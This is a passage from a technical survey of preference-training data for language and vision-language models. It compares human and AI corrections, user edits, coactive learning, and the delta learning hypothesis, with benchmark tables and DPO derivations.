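| Share of answers with an error (%) | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin before training | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| Question-answering data only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
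| With corrections, plain DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| With corrections, weighted loss | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |

Fine-tuning on question answering accounts for half of the overall improvement, 9.6 of the 19.2 points. It did not reduce object or position errors, so the headline figure comes from the corrections. For number errors, most of the improvement came from the question-answering data.

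The weighted loss made little difference. Compared with plain DPO, it lowered the overall rate by two points, or three answers out of 146, and it did worse on numbers. Most of the method's value seems to come from the pairs.

On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions mentioning a nonexistent object fell much further, from 50.5% to 12.2%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model remained as helpful as before. But when GPT-4 graded the model's answers on another benchmark, only the conversation score rose, from 89.3 to 93.1. The score for detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3, and the score for complex reasoning fell from 97.7 to 91.6.

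The researchers also claim that corrections teach a model to avoid mistakes that come from association, such as mentioning a person whenever the image shows a street. They compared how often models invented common objects across all images and in scenes where those objects are typical. Averaged over four kinds of scene, the rate was higher in the typical scenes by 1.7 percentage points for RLHF-V, 5.0 for GPT-4V and 9.2 for LLaVA 1.5. But RLHF-V started from a much lower rate, so its relative increase was about 43%, nearly the same as LLaVA 1.5's 42%. Training on corrections made these mistakes rarer but did not clearly weaken the association behind them.

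RLHF-V's best-known claim is that its model reached about the same hallucination rate with 200 corrections as with 2,200 human rankings from an earlier project, LLaVA-RLHF. The argument about noise predicts this, but the two datasets differ in more than the form of the feedback. The corrections were edits to Muffin's own answers, while the rankings compared answers from a LLaVA model. The prompts and annotators differed too. In a fairer test, the annotators who wrote the corrections would also have ranked several of Muffin's answers to the same prompts.

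Some evidence suggests that corrections help a model more when they are made to its own answers. When the researchers trained LLaVA on the edits to Muffin's answers, LLaVA's hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms. LLaVA is a different model, so the smaller effect could have other causes.

Another experiment supports staying close to what the model can already do. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,200 long image descriptions by GPT-4V, which were more detailed than its own. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but the share of its answers containing a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. The researchers think the model learned to produce detail it couldn't perceive reliably. A corrected answer avoids this problem because it keeps roughly the original level of detail. But the experiment used supervised fine-tuning without rejected responses, so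 it doesn't show what would happen if GPT-4V's descriptions were the chosen responses in preference pairs.

### Corrections by AI models

Other researchers had models make the corrections instead of people. In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied HA-DPO to three vision-language models, with GPT-4 as the corrector. GPT-4 compared each description with detailed human annotations of the image and rewrote any sentences it found that contradicted them.

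GPT-4 made the edits in its own style, so the corrected descriptions differed from the originals in more than accuracy, which correction is supposed to avoid. When the researchers trained on these pairs, the model became less fluent and eventually repeated the same word or sentence. To fix this, they had GPT-4 rewrite both descriptions in each pair, keeping the mistakes in one and the corrections in the other. They obtained 6,000 accurate and 6,000 inaccurate descriptions from 2,000 images, then added about 10,000 pairs of answers to questions. The rewriting made the styles match, but neither description was still in the policy's own words.

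The paper's most striking result is on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether particular objects are in an image, where MiniGPT-4's accuracy rose from 51.13% to 86.13%. But much of the gain came from correcting the model's tendency to answer "yes", which it had done on 98.66% of the questions before training. On the same questions, LLaVA 1.5 improved only from 89.60% to 90.53%.

The effect on full descriptions was small for all three models. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 check every sentence in descriptions of 200 images. The share of sentences with a hallucination fell from 47.3% to 44.4% for MiniGPT-4, from 51.2% to 49.1% for InstructBLIP, and from 36.7% to 34.0% for LLaVA 1.5.

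A later method, HSA-DPO, separates finding a mistake from fixing it. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) first had GPT-4 and GPT-4V label the sentences in a small set of answers. The labels gave each hallucination's type, its severity from one to three, and the reason for calling it a hallucination. The researchers then trained an open model on these labels to detect hallucinations. This detector checks an answer sentence by sentence, and LLaVA 1.5 uses the findings to rewrite the answer. The original and the rewrite form a preference pair.

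The training loss takes severity into account:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - S \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big]\Big).$$

$S$ is the average severity across all sentences in the rejected response, with accurate sentences counting as zero. If the detector classified the third cup as a minor error, the two-sentence description of the table would have $S = 0.5$, and training would push its probability down half as hard as it pushes the chosen response's probability up. An invented person in the same sentence might score three, making $S = 1.5$.

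The researchers tested what each part of the method contributed when they trained LLaVA 1.5:

| Version of HSA-DPO | Object HalBench response rate (%) | AMBER response rate (%) | AMBER coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 before training | 46.3 | 36.4 | 51.0 |
| Full method | 5.3 | 13.4 | 47.3 |
| Without severity weights | 6.7 | 15.5 | 47.8 |
| Coarse feedback from GPT-4V | 17.0 | 27.3 | 53.6 |
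| Rewriting without the detector | 42.1 | 32.4 | 52.1 |

The last row is strong evidence for the first half of the case for correction, that knowing where the mistake is helps. When LLaVA 1.5 rewrote answers without being told what was wrong, the resulting pairs were almost useless. When it was given the errors the detector found, it produced pairs that nearly eliminated invented objects on Object HalBench. The corrector needed reliable information about the errors, but it did not have to write better than the policy.

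As hallucinations fell, coverage also fell, from 51.0% to 47.3% of the annotated objects, so the trained model left out more of what was there. Xiao and colleagues report even lower coverage, 46.1%, for RLHF-V. This may be because annotators can often fix a hallucination by deleting it, but have no reason to add a missed object when checking for false statements. The gains from HSA-DPO were largest for the existence and number of objects and smallest for actions and relations between objects, which were rare among the corrections.

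For text models, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues developed a similar method called CLAIR, in which a stronger model makes small revisions to the policy's answers.

### Combining a choice with an edit

Developers can combine ranking and correction. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built Llama 3, describes collecting preference data for images and letting annotators edit the chosen response to remove inaccuracies. The comparison selects the better of two answers, and the edit corrects its remaining errors so that training doesn't reinforce them.

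Correcting answers can also keep hard prompts in the training data. For Llama 3's code data, Meta had an earlier version of the model grade sampled answers for correctness and style, and kept only those with a perfect score. Benchmark results got worse at first, mainly because the filter had removed many of the hardest prompts. Meta then revised answers to some of these prompts until they passed. This data was for supervised fine-tuning, but the same problem arises in preference training if a filter requires a good sample, because it discards the prompts on which the model never produces one.

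### Learning from users' edits

People who use a writing or coding assistant often edit its output anyway, because they need the finished text. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model can learn from these edits, starting from the observation that each edit provides three kinds of feedback. The edited text is a demonstration of what the user wanted. The edited and original texts together form a preference pair. The amount of editing is a penalty, measured as the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original into the edited text.

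To analyze the preference pairs, they need an assumption about how users edit. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a user shown response $y$ to prompt $x$ changes it to $y'$, and let $\pi_\star$ be the best policy, the one that minimizes expected editing while staying close to the reference model. The researchers assume that

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}.$$

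This condition is called the balance equation. Suppose the best policy is nine times as likely to write the description with two cups as the one with three. Users shown "three cups" must then change it to "two cups" nine times as often as users shown "two cups" change it to "three cups".

The equation makes it legitimate to use DPO on edits. A pair containing $y$ and $y'$ can come about in two ways: the reference model writes $y$ and the user changes it to $y'$, or the reverse. The first happens with probability $a = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, q(y' \mid x, y)$. Swapping $y$ and $y'$ in this product gives $b$, the probability of the second. The probability that $y'$ is the edited version is therefore

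$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{a}{a + b} = \sigma\Big(\frac{c(x,y) - c(x,y')}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $c(x,y)$ is the amount of editing that response $y$ needs on average. The second step uses the balance equation and the known form of the best policy. The result is the Bradley-Terry model, with a low editing cost in place of a high reward. DPO can use the pairs even though a user, not the policy, wrote one of the responses.

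The assumed equation has the odd requirement that users occasionally change a right answer into a wrong one, rather than only fix mistakes. This is because the best policy stays close to the reference model, so it gives some probability to every answer the reference model can write, including wrong ones.

The researchers then derive bounds on how far each training method can fall short of the best policy:

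| How training uses the edit | Method | What the bound depends on |
|---|---|---|
| As a demonstration | Supervised fine-tuning on the edited text | How likely users are to produce the best answer, and how far the reference model is from the best policy |
| As a preference | DPO on the edited and original texts | How well the pairs cover the differences between possible policies |
| As a cost | Reinforcement learning with a learned model of editing cost | How well the reference model's answers cover the best policy's answers, and how complicated the cost function is |

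For all three methods, halving the target error takes about four times as many edits. Supervised fine-tuning also has an error that more data can't remove. If users turn any response into the best one with probability at least $\gamma_{\min}$, this leftover error is at most proportional to $(1 - \gamma_{\min})$ times the distance between the reference model and the best policy. It can therefore be large when users often stop after a partial improvement. The bound for DPO has no such term, because DPO only needs the edited response to be better than the original. It does require the pairs to cover the relevant responses, which is hard to satisfy if users write things the model almost never would.

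Misra and colleagues tested the theory on summaries and emails written by Llama 3.1 8B. The "users" were simulated by another language model, Qwen 3 32B, which received a hidden list of preferences, such as bullet points or a professional greeting. A strong user edited each text to satisfy the whole list, while a weak user picked only some of the items. The researchers collected 20,000 edits of summaries and 10,000 of emails from each type of user. They then measured how much editing a strong user had to do on 200 new texts, relative to the length of the model's answer:

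| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

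Supervised fine-tuning behaved as the theory predicts. On summaries, it nearly halved the editing needed when the model learned from thorough edits, but barely reduced it when the model learned from partial ones. With partial edits, DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning on both tasks. But after DPO on thorough edits to summaries, the model needed more correction than before training, which the theory does not explain. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to cut off the repetitions before measuring.

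Adding the supervised loss to the DPO loss gave by far the best summaries, probably because DPO alone can make the edited text less probable and the supervised term prevents this. But on emails with partial edits, the combination did worse than DPO alone. The last method in the table keeps all the trained models and uses the amount of editing during deployment to decide which one should answer next. It was not the best in any column, but its largest gap to the best method was smaller than any other method's. The main patterns also held when a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user at test time.

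These edits differ from the ones in RLHF-V because the simulated users wanted changes of tone and format, which Yu and colleagues would count as shallow bias or noise when the goal is accuracy. A user's edit can mix a factual correction with a personal preference, and the pair alone doesn't show which is which. Misra and colleagues leave tests with human users to future work.

### Coactive learning

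Misra and colleagues write that they know of no earlier theory of learning from edits, but work on search engines and recommendations includes a close predecessor. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) analyzes systems that present a result and receive a somewhat better one from the user. One of its examples is a person correcting a machine translation.

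In each round $t$, the system sees a context $x_t$ and presents a result $y_t$, and the user returns $\bar{y}_t$. The user's result doesn't have to be the best possible one, $y_t^*$. It only has to close some fraction $\alpha$ of the gap:

$$U(x_t, \bar{y}_t) - U(x_t, y_t) \ge \alpha\,\big(U(x_t, y_t^*) - U(x_t, y_t)\big) - \xi_t.$$

$U$ is the value of a result to the user, which the system never observes, and $\xi_t$ allows for feedback that falls short of the required improvement. In the table example, changing "three cups" to "some cups" would count as useful feedback, even though "two cups" would be better. Yu and colleagues ask more of their annotators, who are supposed to produce an answer with no factual errors.

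The learning algorithm is simple. It represents each result by a list of numerical features $\phi$, scores the result with a list of weights $w$, and presents the one with the highest score. After the user responds, it updates the weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t, \bar{y}_t) - \phi(x_t, y_t).$$

The update adds the features of the improved result and subtracts those of the original, much like DPO's gradient with its chosen and rejected responses. If the true value $U$ is also a weighted sum of the features, with weights $w_*$, then the average shortfall from the best results over $T$ rounds is at most

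$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \xi_t + \frac{2R\,\lVert w_* \rVert}{\alpha \sqrt{T}},$$

where $R$ is a limit on the size of the feature lists. The second term shrinks as feedback accumulates, and four times as many rounds cut it in half. Small improvements still lead to the best results eventually, but if users close only half as much of the gap each time, the bound doubles. The first term covers bad edits, and it doesn't shrink if users keep making them at the same rate. Shivaswamy and Joachims also proved that no algorithm can improve on the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate in general.

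This guarantee assumes that the system receives feedback on its latest output in every round, whereas a fixed set of 1,400 corrections covers only an old model's output. It also assumes that an output's value is a simple weighted sum, which is unlikely for a language model's answers. The idea that corrections can be useful without being perfect still applies.

The researchers checked whether real users provide such improvements by looking at the web searches of 16 students. They built a new ranking of each question's results by moving everything the student had clicked to the top. The new ranking was better than the original in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%, according to human assessors' relevance judgments. The feedback remained accurate when the researchers deliberately showed some students worse rankings, which are easier to improve.

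Robotics researchers later adopted the approach. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) extends the same kind of bound to robots that learn to move objects when a person improves the robot's planned movements. *POLAR* (2022), a software framework for learning from robot users, treats a suggested improvement as a preference for the suggested action over the one the robot tried. It recommends assuming that suggestions are noisier than comparisons, whereas Yu and colleagues found corrections clearer than rankings. This may be because an annotator can check an edited description against the photograph, while someone wearing a robotic exoskeleton has to suggest a new way of walking before trying it.

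## The case that the quality of the pair matters more than its source

Ranking and correction both produce a pair in which one response is better than the other. On a third view, the pair's value depends on how good the two responses are, and their source matters mainly because it affects their quality. Proponents of this view disagree about which aspect of quality matters. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a model learns from the gap between the responses, even if both are poor. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that the result depends mostly on how good the chosen response is.

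### Learning from two weak answers

The delta learning hypothesis concerns pairs whose chosen response is better than the rejected one but no better than what the model already writes. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response should do nothing or make the model worse. According to the hypothesis, preference training on the pair can still improve the model, even beyond the quality of the chosen response.

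Geng and colleagues first tested this by counting the bold section headings in a model's answers. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average. After supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. When the researchers reversed the pairs, the number fell to 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, it hardly changed. The pairs taught the model whether to write more or fewer headings, but not how many to write.

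They then tried the idea on Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, starting from the version that had only had supervised fine-tuning. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote all the chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B all the rejected ones, so no judge was needed. The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3's original preference data, which came from much larger models with GPT-4o as the judge, gave 63.0. Even answers from the 1.5B model, which scored 11 points below the starting model, raised the average to 59.3 when paired with rejected answers from a 0.5B model.

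To vary the gap, the researchers used seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of one to five. The trained model improved as the average gap in ratings grew to about 0.55 points, but larger gaps brought no further improvement. Two datasets made the model worse. Both used the 72B model's answers as the chosen responses, with the 32B model's answers as the rejected ones in one dataset and the 14B model's in the other. In both cases, the chosen and rejected responses became less probable during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does most harm when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

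Supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses helped only when they came from a model stronger than the starting one. DPO helped whatever the strength of the chosen model, provided that model was paired with its best available partner, and DPO on the 3B model's answers helped more than supervised fine-tuning on the 72B model's. The starting model had already learned from strong demonstrations, so supervised fine-tuning may have had less to add. Better chosen responses improved DPO's results until they roughly matched the starting model's level, and made little difference after that.

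### Why a gap can be enough

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. The student has parameters $\theta$ and gives the label 1 to a data point $x$ with probability $\sigma(\theta \cdot x)$. Two teachers, $\theta_w$ and $\theta_l$, label every point as $y_w$ and $y_l$, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels. The gradient of the log-probability of a label $y$ is $(y - \sigma(\theta \cdot x))\,x$, so the difference between the two gradients is

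$$(y_w - y_l)\,x.$$

The student's own prediction has cancelled, and points on which the teachers agree contribute nothing. Averaged over normally distributed data, the update points along

$$v = \frac{\theta_w}{\lVert\theta_w\rVert} - \frac{\theta_l}{\lVert\theta_l\rVert}.$$

In this setting, a classifier's accuracy depends only on the cosine of the angle between its parameters and the true rule $\theta^*$. Call this cosine $\alpha_w$ for the better teacher, $\alpha_l$ for the worse one and $\alpha_0$ for the student. If $\theta^*$ has length one, the update $v$ satisfies $v \cdot \theta^* = \alpha_w - \alpha_l$. With teacher cosines of 0.5 and 0.3, the update has a component of 0.2 towards $\theta^*$, even if the student's cosine is already 0.8.

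The update also contains the teachers' mistakes. The student improves if

$$(\alpha_w - \alpha_l)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle \theta_0^{\perp}, v^{\perp} \rangle > 0,$$

where $\theta_0^{\perp}$ and $v^{\perp}$ are the parts of the student's parameters (scaled to length one) and of the update that have nothing to do with the true rule. The first term is the useful signal, which shrinks as the student approaches the truth. The second is large when the update reinforces mistakes the student already makes. With many dimensions, the errors of most teachers are nearly unrelated to the student's, so the condition usually holds, provided training stops before the student has absorbed too many of the teachers' errors.

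An error that both teachers make cancels out of $v$, so training neither teaches nor corrects it. The same happens with ranked samples when the policy writes "three cups" in every one.

### When the chosen response decides the result

The argument in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* starts from the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. If the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones come independently from $\pi_l$, that policy is

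$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

When $\beta = 1$ and the reference model writes the rejected responses, this reduces to $\pi_w$, so the policy learns to imitate the chosen responses. The researchers conclude that the quality of those responses limits what DPO can achieve.

At the usual settings of $\beta$, however, the policy can go further under the formula. Suppose 20% of the reference model's descriptions and 30% of the chosen ones count the cups correctly. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, and the optimal policy counts correctly about 98% of the time. Training normally stops well before this optimum, but the exponent helps explain how three headings could turn into 81. The exponent also amplifies every other difference between chosen and rejected responses.

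A separate argument covers the case in which the chosen responses stay fixed while the current policy keeps writing new rejected ones. When $\beta$ is small, the factor $\sigma(-(r_w - r_l))$ in DPO's gradient stays close to one half, leaving the gradient for the chosen response minus the gradient for the rejected one. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the latter is zero, because the probabilities of all responses always add up to one:

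$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

What remains is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and the next term in the approximation adds a KL penalty:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]\Big).$$

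The two methods performed similarly in practice. On prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of questions with answers from several models, this form of online DPO reached a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 37.6%, while supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses reached 35.8%. On a smaller collection, Open Assistant 2, the win rates were 19.0% and 18.7%.

The argument is relevant to corrections, which also pair an outside chosen response with a rejected response from the policy. At the first training step, the factor is exactly one half and the average gradient of the rejected responses is zero, so the average update points in the same direction as supervised fine-tuning on the corrected text. The rejected responses still reduce noise in any real batch by cancelling the gradient from text that the two responses share. Once the policy has moved away from a fixed set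 of rejected responses, their average gradient is no longer zero, and the average update no longer matches supervised fine-tuning.

The researchers next varied one side of the pair at a time. They started from the same Tülu 3 model as Geng and colleagues, and used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt from best to worst. These are the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates with UltraFeedback prompts, compared with 12.7% before training:

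| Quality of the response that varies | Chosen varies, worst response rejected (%) | Rejected varies, best response chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 36.5 | – |
| High | 30.9 | 33.6 |
| Medium | 26.7 | 34.2 |
| Low | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Worst | – | 36.5 |

Better chosen responses helped far more than worse rejected ones. But improving the chosen response alone also widens the gap in quality between the two, so the researchers tested the two effects separately. With identical chosen responses, widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 points on the reward model's scale added 1.4 points to the win rate, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 in another dataset added 0.8. With gaps of similar size, better chosen responses added seven to nine points to the win rate.

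Their last experiment complicates the claim that the rejected response matters little. They mixed in pairs whose rejected responses the policy had written. When these made up 10% of the data, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, more than it had ever changed when they varied the quality of the rejected response. With poor chosen responses, the win rate rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about two points with the better dataset. So the source of the rejected response can matter a good deal even when its quality matters little, as supporters of both ranking and correction would expect.

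### Whether the two findings conflict

The two papers mostly agree that once the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses is wide enough, making the rejected response worse adds little. But Xiao, Ye and colleagues found that a model trained on its own ranked samples learns little when the rejected response is almost as good as the chosen one.

The studies disagree mainly about how much it helps to improve the chosen response beyond the model's own level, and their choice of benchmarks explains part of the disagreement. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, replacing low-quality chosen responses with the best ones added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval but only 1.1 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 0.9 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, only one of which was AlpacaEval, so a similar effect would have looked much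 smaller in their average.

The range of quality may explain some of the rest. UltraFeedback includes answers from weak older models, and many of the low-quality chosen responses were probably worse than the starting model's own. Geng and colleagues also found that raising the quality of the chosen responses helps in that range. Both sets of results fit a rule that the chosen response should be at least about as good as the model's own and clearly better than the rejected one. They don't show how much a model gains from chosen responses far above its level.

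### Gaps between models and gaps within pairs

A larger model writes better answers on average, but not to every prompt. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, therefore distinguish the gap in ability between the two models that write the responses from the gap in quality within each pair. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, Nemotron-8B, on mathematics problems. A 3B model wrote every rejected solution, and increasingly able models wrote the chosen ones. Mathematics scores barely changed, but science and coding scores rose steadily. The gap within pairs also widened, from 0.96 to 2.08 on a five-point scale for whether each step of a solution follows from the last.

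Some pairs contributed much more than others. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps worked about as well as training on all 16,500. Gaps in how well the steps followed were the most reliable guide to which pairs to keep.

A different experiment by Lee and colleagues is harder to reconcile with delta learning. They trained a model on all four combinations of pairs, in which the preferred and rejected solutions could each be correct or incorrect. The model scored about 71.1% on mathematics before this training, and every combination raised its score, to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones worked best, but the reverse also helped. Lee and colleagues infer that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, not in the final answer. But if correct solutions also tend to be better reasoned, reversing the pairs should reverse that difference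 too, so part of the gain may be unrelated to the difference in quality within each pair.

A wide gap can also teach the wrong lesson. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider a feature that should not affect the preference, such as bullet points. If it appears in a fraction $p_w$ of chosen responses and $p_l$ of rejected ones, a classifier that looks only at this feature picks out the chosen response with accuracy

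$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_w - p_l \rvert.$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the classifier is right 75% of the time, and collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help. In the researchers' data, Qwen3 4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3 0.6B in 82% of pairs. For one pair of models, formatting alone perfectly separated the chosen answers to mathematics problems from the rejected ones.

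A 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average from its original preference data, which came from many models and a judge. The same model lost 0.1 points when a single pair of models rewrote the responses to the same prompts, averaged over several pairs. Drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, helped three of the four models tested, but the results remained well short of those from the judged data. These findings show that the Tülu 3 recipe doesn't work everywhere, though they don't overturn the original experiment, which used different models.

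In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small set of added weights on data from each of three pairs of models, then merged the sets. This raised Qwen3-8B's average on reasoning benchmarks by 6.8 points, compared with 4.7 for the best single pair, although every model that wrote the data was weaker than Qwen3-8B. Training on data from all the pairs together did worse than training on the best single pair.

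In the formula from Curci and colleagues, ranking a model's own samples and making small edits both keep $p_w$ and $p_l$ close. The two can diverge if the judge favours the feature or the corrector rewrites the whole answer in its own style.

In UltraFeedback, the two responses' scores differ by less than one point in about half the pairs. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, confirmed that DPO works worse on such pairs, but found a use for some of them. They ran DPO on the clearer pairs first, then supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.5. With this method, Llama 3 8B had a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO. But the win rate fell to 3.8% when they raised the threshold to 1.5, and even the best version did worse than ordinary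 DPO on Arena-Hard, another benchmark that uses a model as judge.

The recorded order of a pair can also be doubtful. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked five open preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of the datasets, its scores matched the recorded preference in only 70 to 80% of pairs. They then combined the best parts of all five, filtering by the reward model's scores, the quality of the prompt and the type of task. The mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and gave better results on key benchmarks.

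### Delta learning in open models

At least two recent families of open models have used delta learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, describes 200,000 pairs for training reasoning models. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses, and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. An early 7-billion-parameter version averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks before training on these pairs. Further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Reinforcement learning after DPO brought the average to 74.1, compared with 71.9 without DPO, though each figure comes from a single run.

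This is strong evidence that a model can learn something from a pair that it can't learn from the chosen response alone. It is weaker evidence that a model can learn from poor answers, since Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks, far above the model in training. The Olmo team also used this method for a practical reason, as few open reasoning models were available to supply varied answers for a judge to compare. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, the team added pairs labelled by a judge, and the two kinds of data worked better together than either did alone.

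*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training Instella-MoE on the same reasoning pairs. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts. At first, DPO made it less accurate. After the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly across those parts, DPO improved the model's responses and preserved its reasoning.

### What this predicts for ranking and correction

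Two samples from the same policy are often similar in quality, so ranked pairs tend to have small gaps. The chosen response also can't be better than the policy's best sample. On the delta learning account, that response is good enough if the gap is sufficiently wide. Geng and colleagues tested a related case by training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B version. The 8B model's average score rose only from 63.9 to 64.3, but supervised fine-tuning on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. If the quality of the chosen response matters instead, ranking should stop helping once the policy's best samples stop improving.

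A correction can be better than anything the policy would write. If training results depend on the quality of the chosen response, the advantage of corrections should grow with the corrector's ability. If they depend on the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses, a modest corrector should do nearly as well as an excellent one, provided its edits are real improvements. Geng and colleagues suggest collecting light human edits of weak models' answers as a source of useful gaps.

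The 0.55-point threshold doesn't apply directly to corrections. Changing "three cups" to "two cups" may barely alter a judge's overall score, so a filter that removes pairs with small gaps might discard the pair. In a ranked pair, a small gap often means it is unclear which answer is better, but in a correction pair the corrected answer is clearly better. However, Pang and colleagues suggest that nearly identical responses can make gradients unstable and lower the probability of both responses, and few pairs are as alike as an answer and its correction.

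The chosen-quality account also implies that if a strong model's fresh answer and its edit of the policy's answer are equally good, they should be equally useful. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues directly compared pairs built from each kind of answer.

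## Can a model learn from a correction it would rarely have written?

Improving the chosen response helps only if training can move the policy toward it. But a correction may contain words the policy would almost never choose, and Yang and colleagues argue that the policy can't learn from such text through DPO. If they are right, much of the quality a corrector adds is wasted.

### The argument from the reference model

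The first part of their argument concerns the penalty on KL divergence from the reference model. For every response $y$, the divergence contains the term

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

If the reference model gives a correction zero probability and the policy gives it any positive probability, the penalty for diverging from the reference model is infinite. No finite reward can offset it, so the best policy never writes the correction.

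In DPO's gradient, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. Yang and colleagues expect the first update on an unlikely correction to raise its implicit reward so much that the weight falls to almost zero. The pair then has almost no further effect on training, even though the correction may have become a hundred times more likely and still be too rare for the model ever to write.

However, a language model never assigns a token a probability of exactly zero. It computes probabilities with a softmax, which takes the exponential of each token's score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so every probability is positive. The KL penalty is therefore finite. In the earlier example, the policy gave the phrase "egg coddlers" one chance in a million. Raising that chance to 50% would add about 6.2 to the KL divergence at that point in the text. With $\beta = 0.1$, this subtracts about 0.6 from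 the reward, and a good correction could easily add more than that.

### One word and a full rewrite

The same kind of arithmetic shows how DPO's weight falls during training. Suppose the policy is describing the table and gives "three" a probability of 0.60 and "two" a probability of 0.01. To make the two words equally likely, training must raise "two" relative to "three" by a factor of 60, or $\ln 60 = 4.1$ nats of log-probability (one nat is a factor of about 2.7). If the rest of the response stays the same, the margin $r_w - r_l$ is then 0.41 and the weight is 0.40. The pair therefore keeps at least four-fifths of its initial weight until the model is as likely to write the correct number as the wrong one.

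A full rewrite is different because the gap in log-probability adds up over the whole answer. If a corrector replaces a 100-token answer with one of the same length whose tokens are each one nat less likely under the model, the total gap is 100 nats.

| Correction | Gap to close (nats) | Margin at $\beta = 0.1$ | Weight once the gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two" at 0.01, against "three" at 0.60 | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
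| "Egg coddlers" at one in a million, against "cups" at 0.60 | 13.3 | 1.33 | 0.21 |
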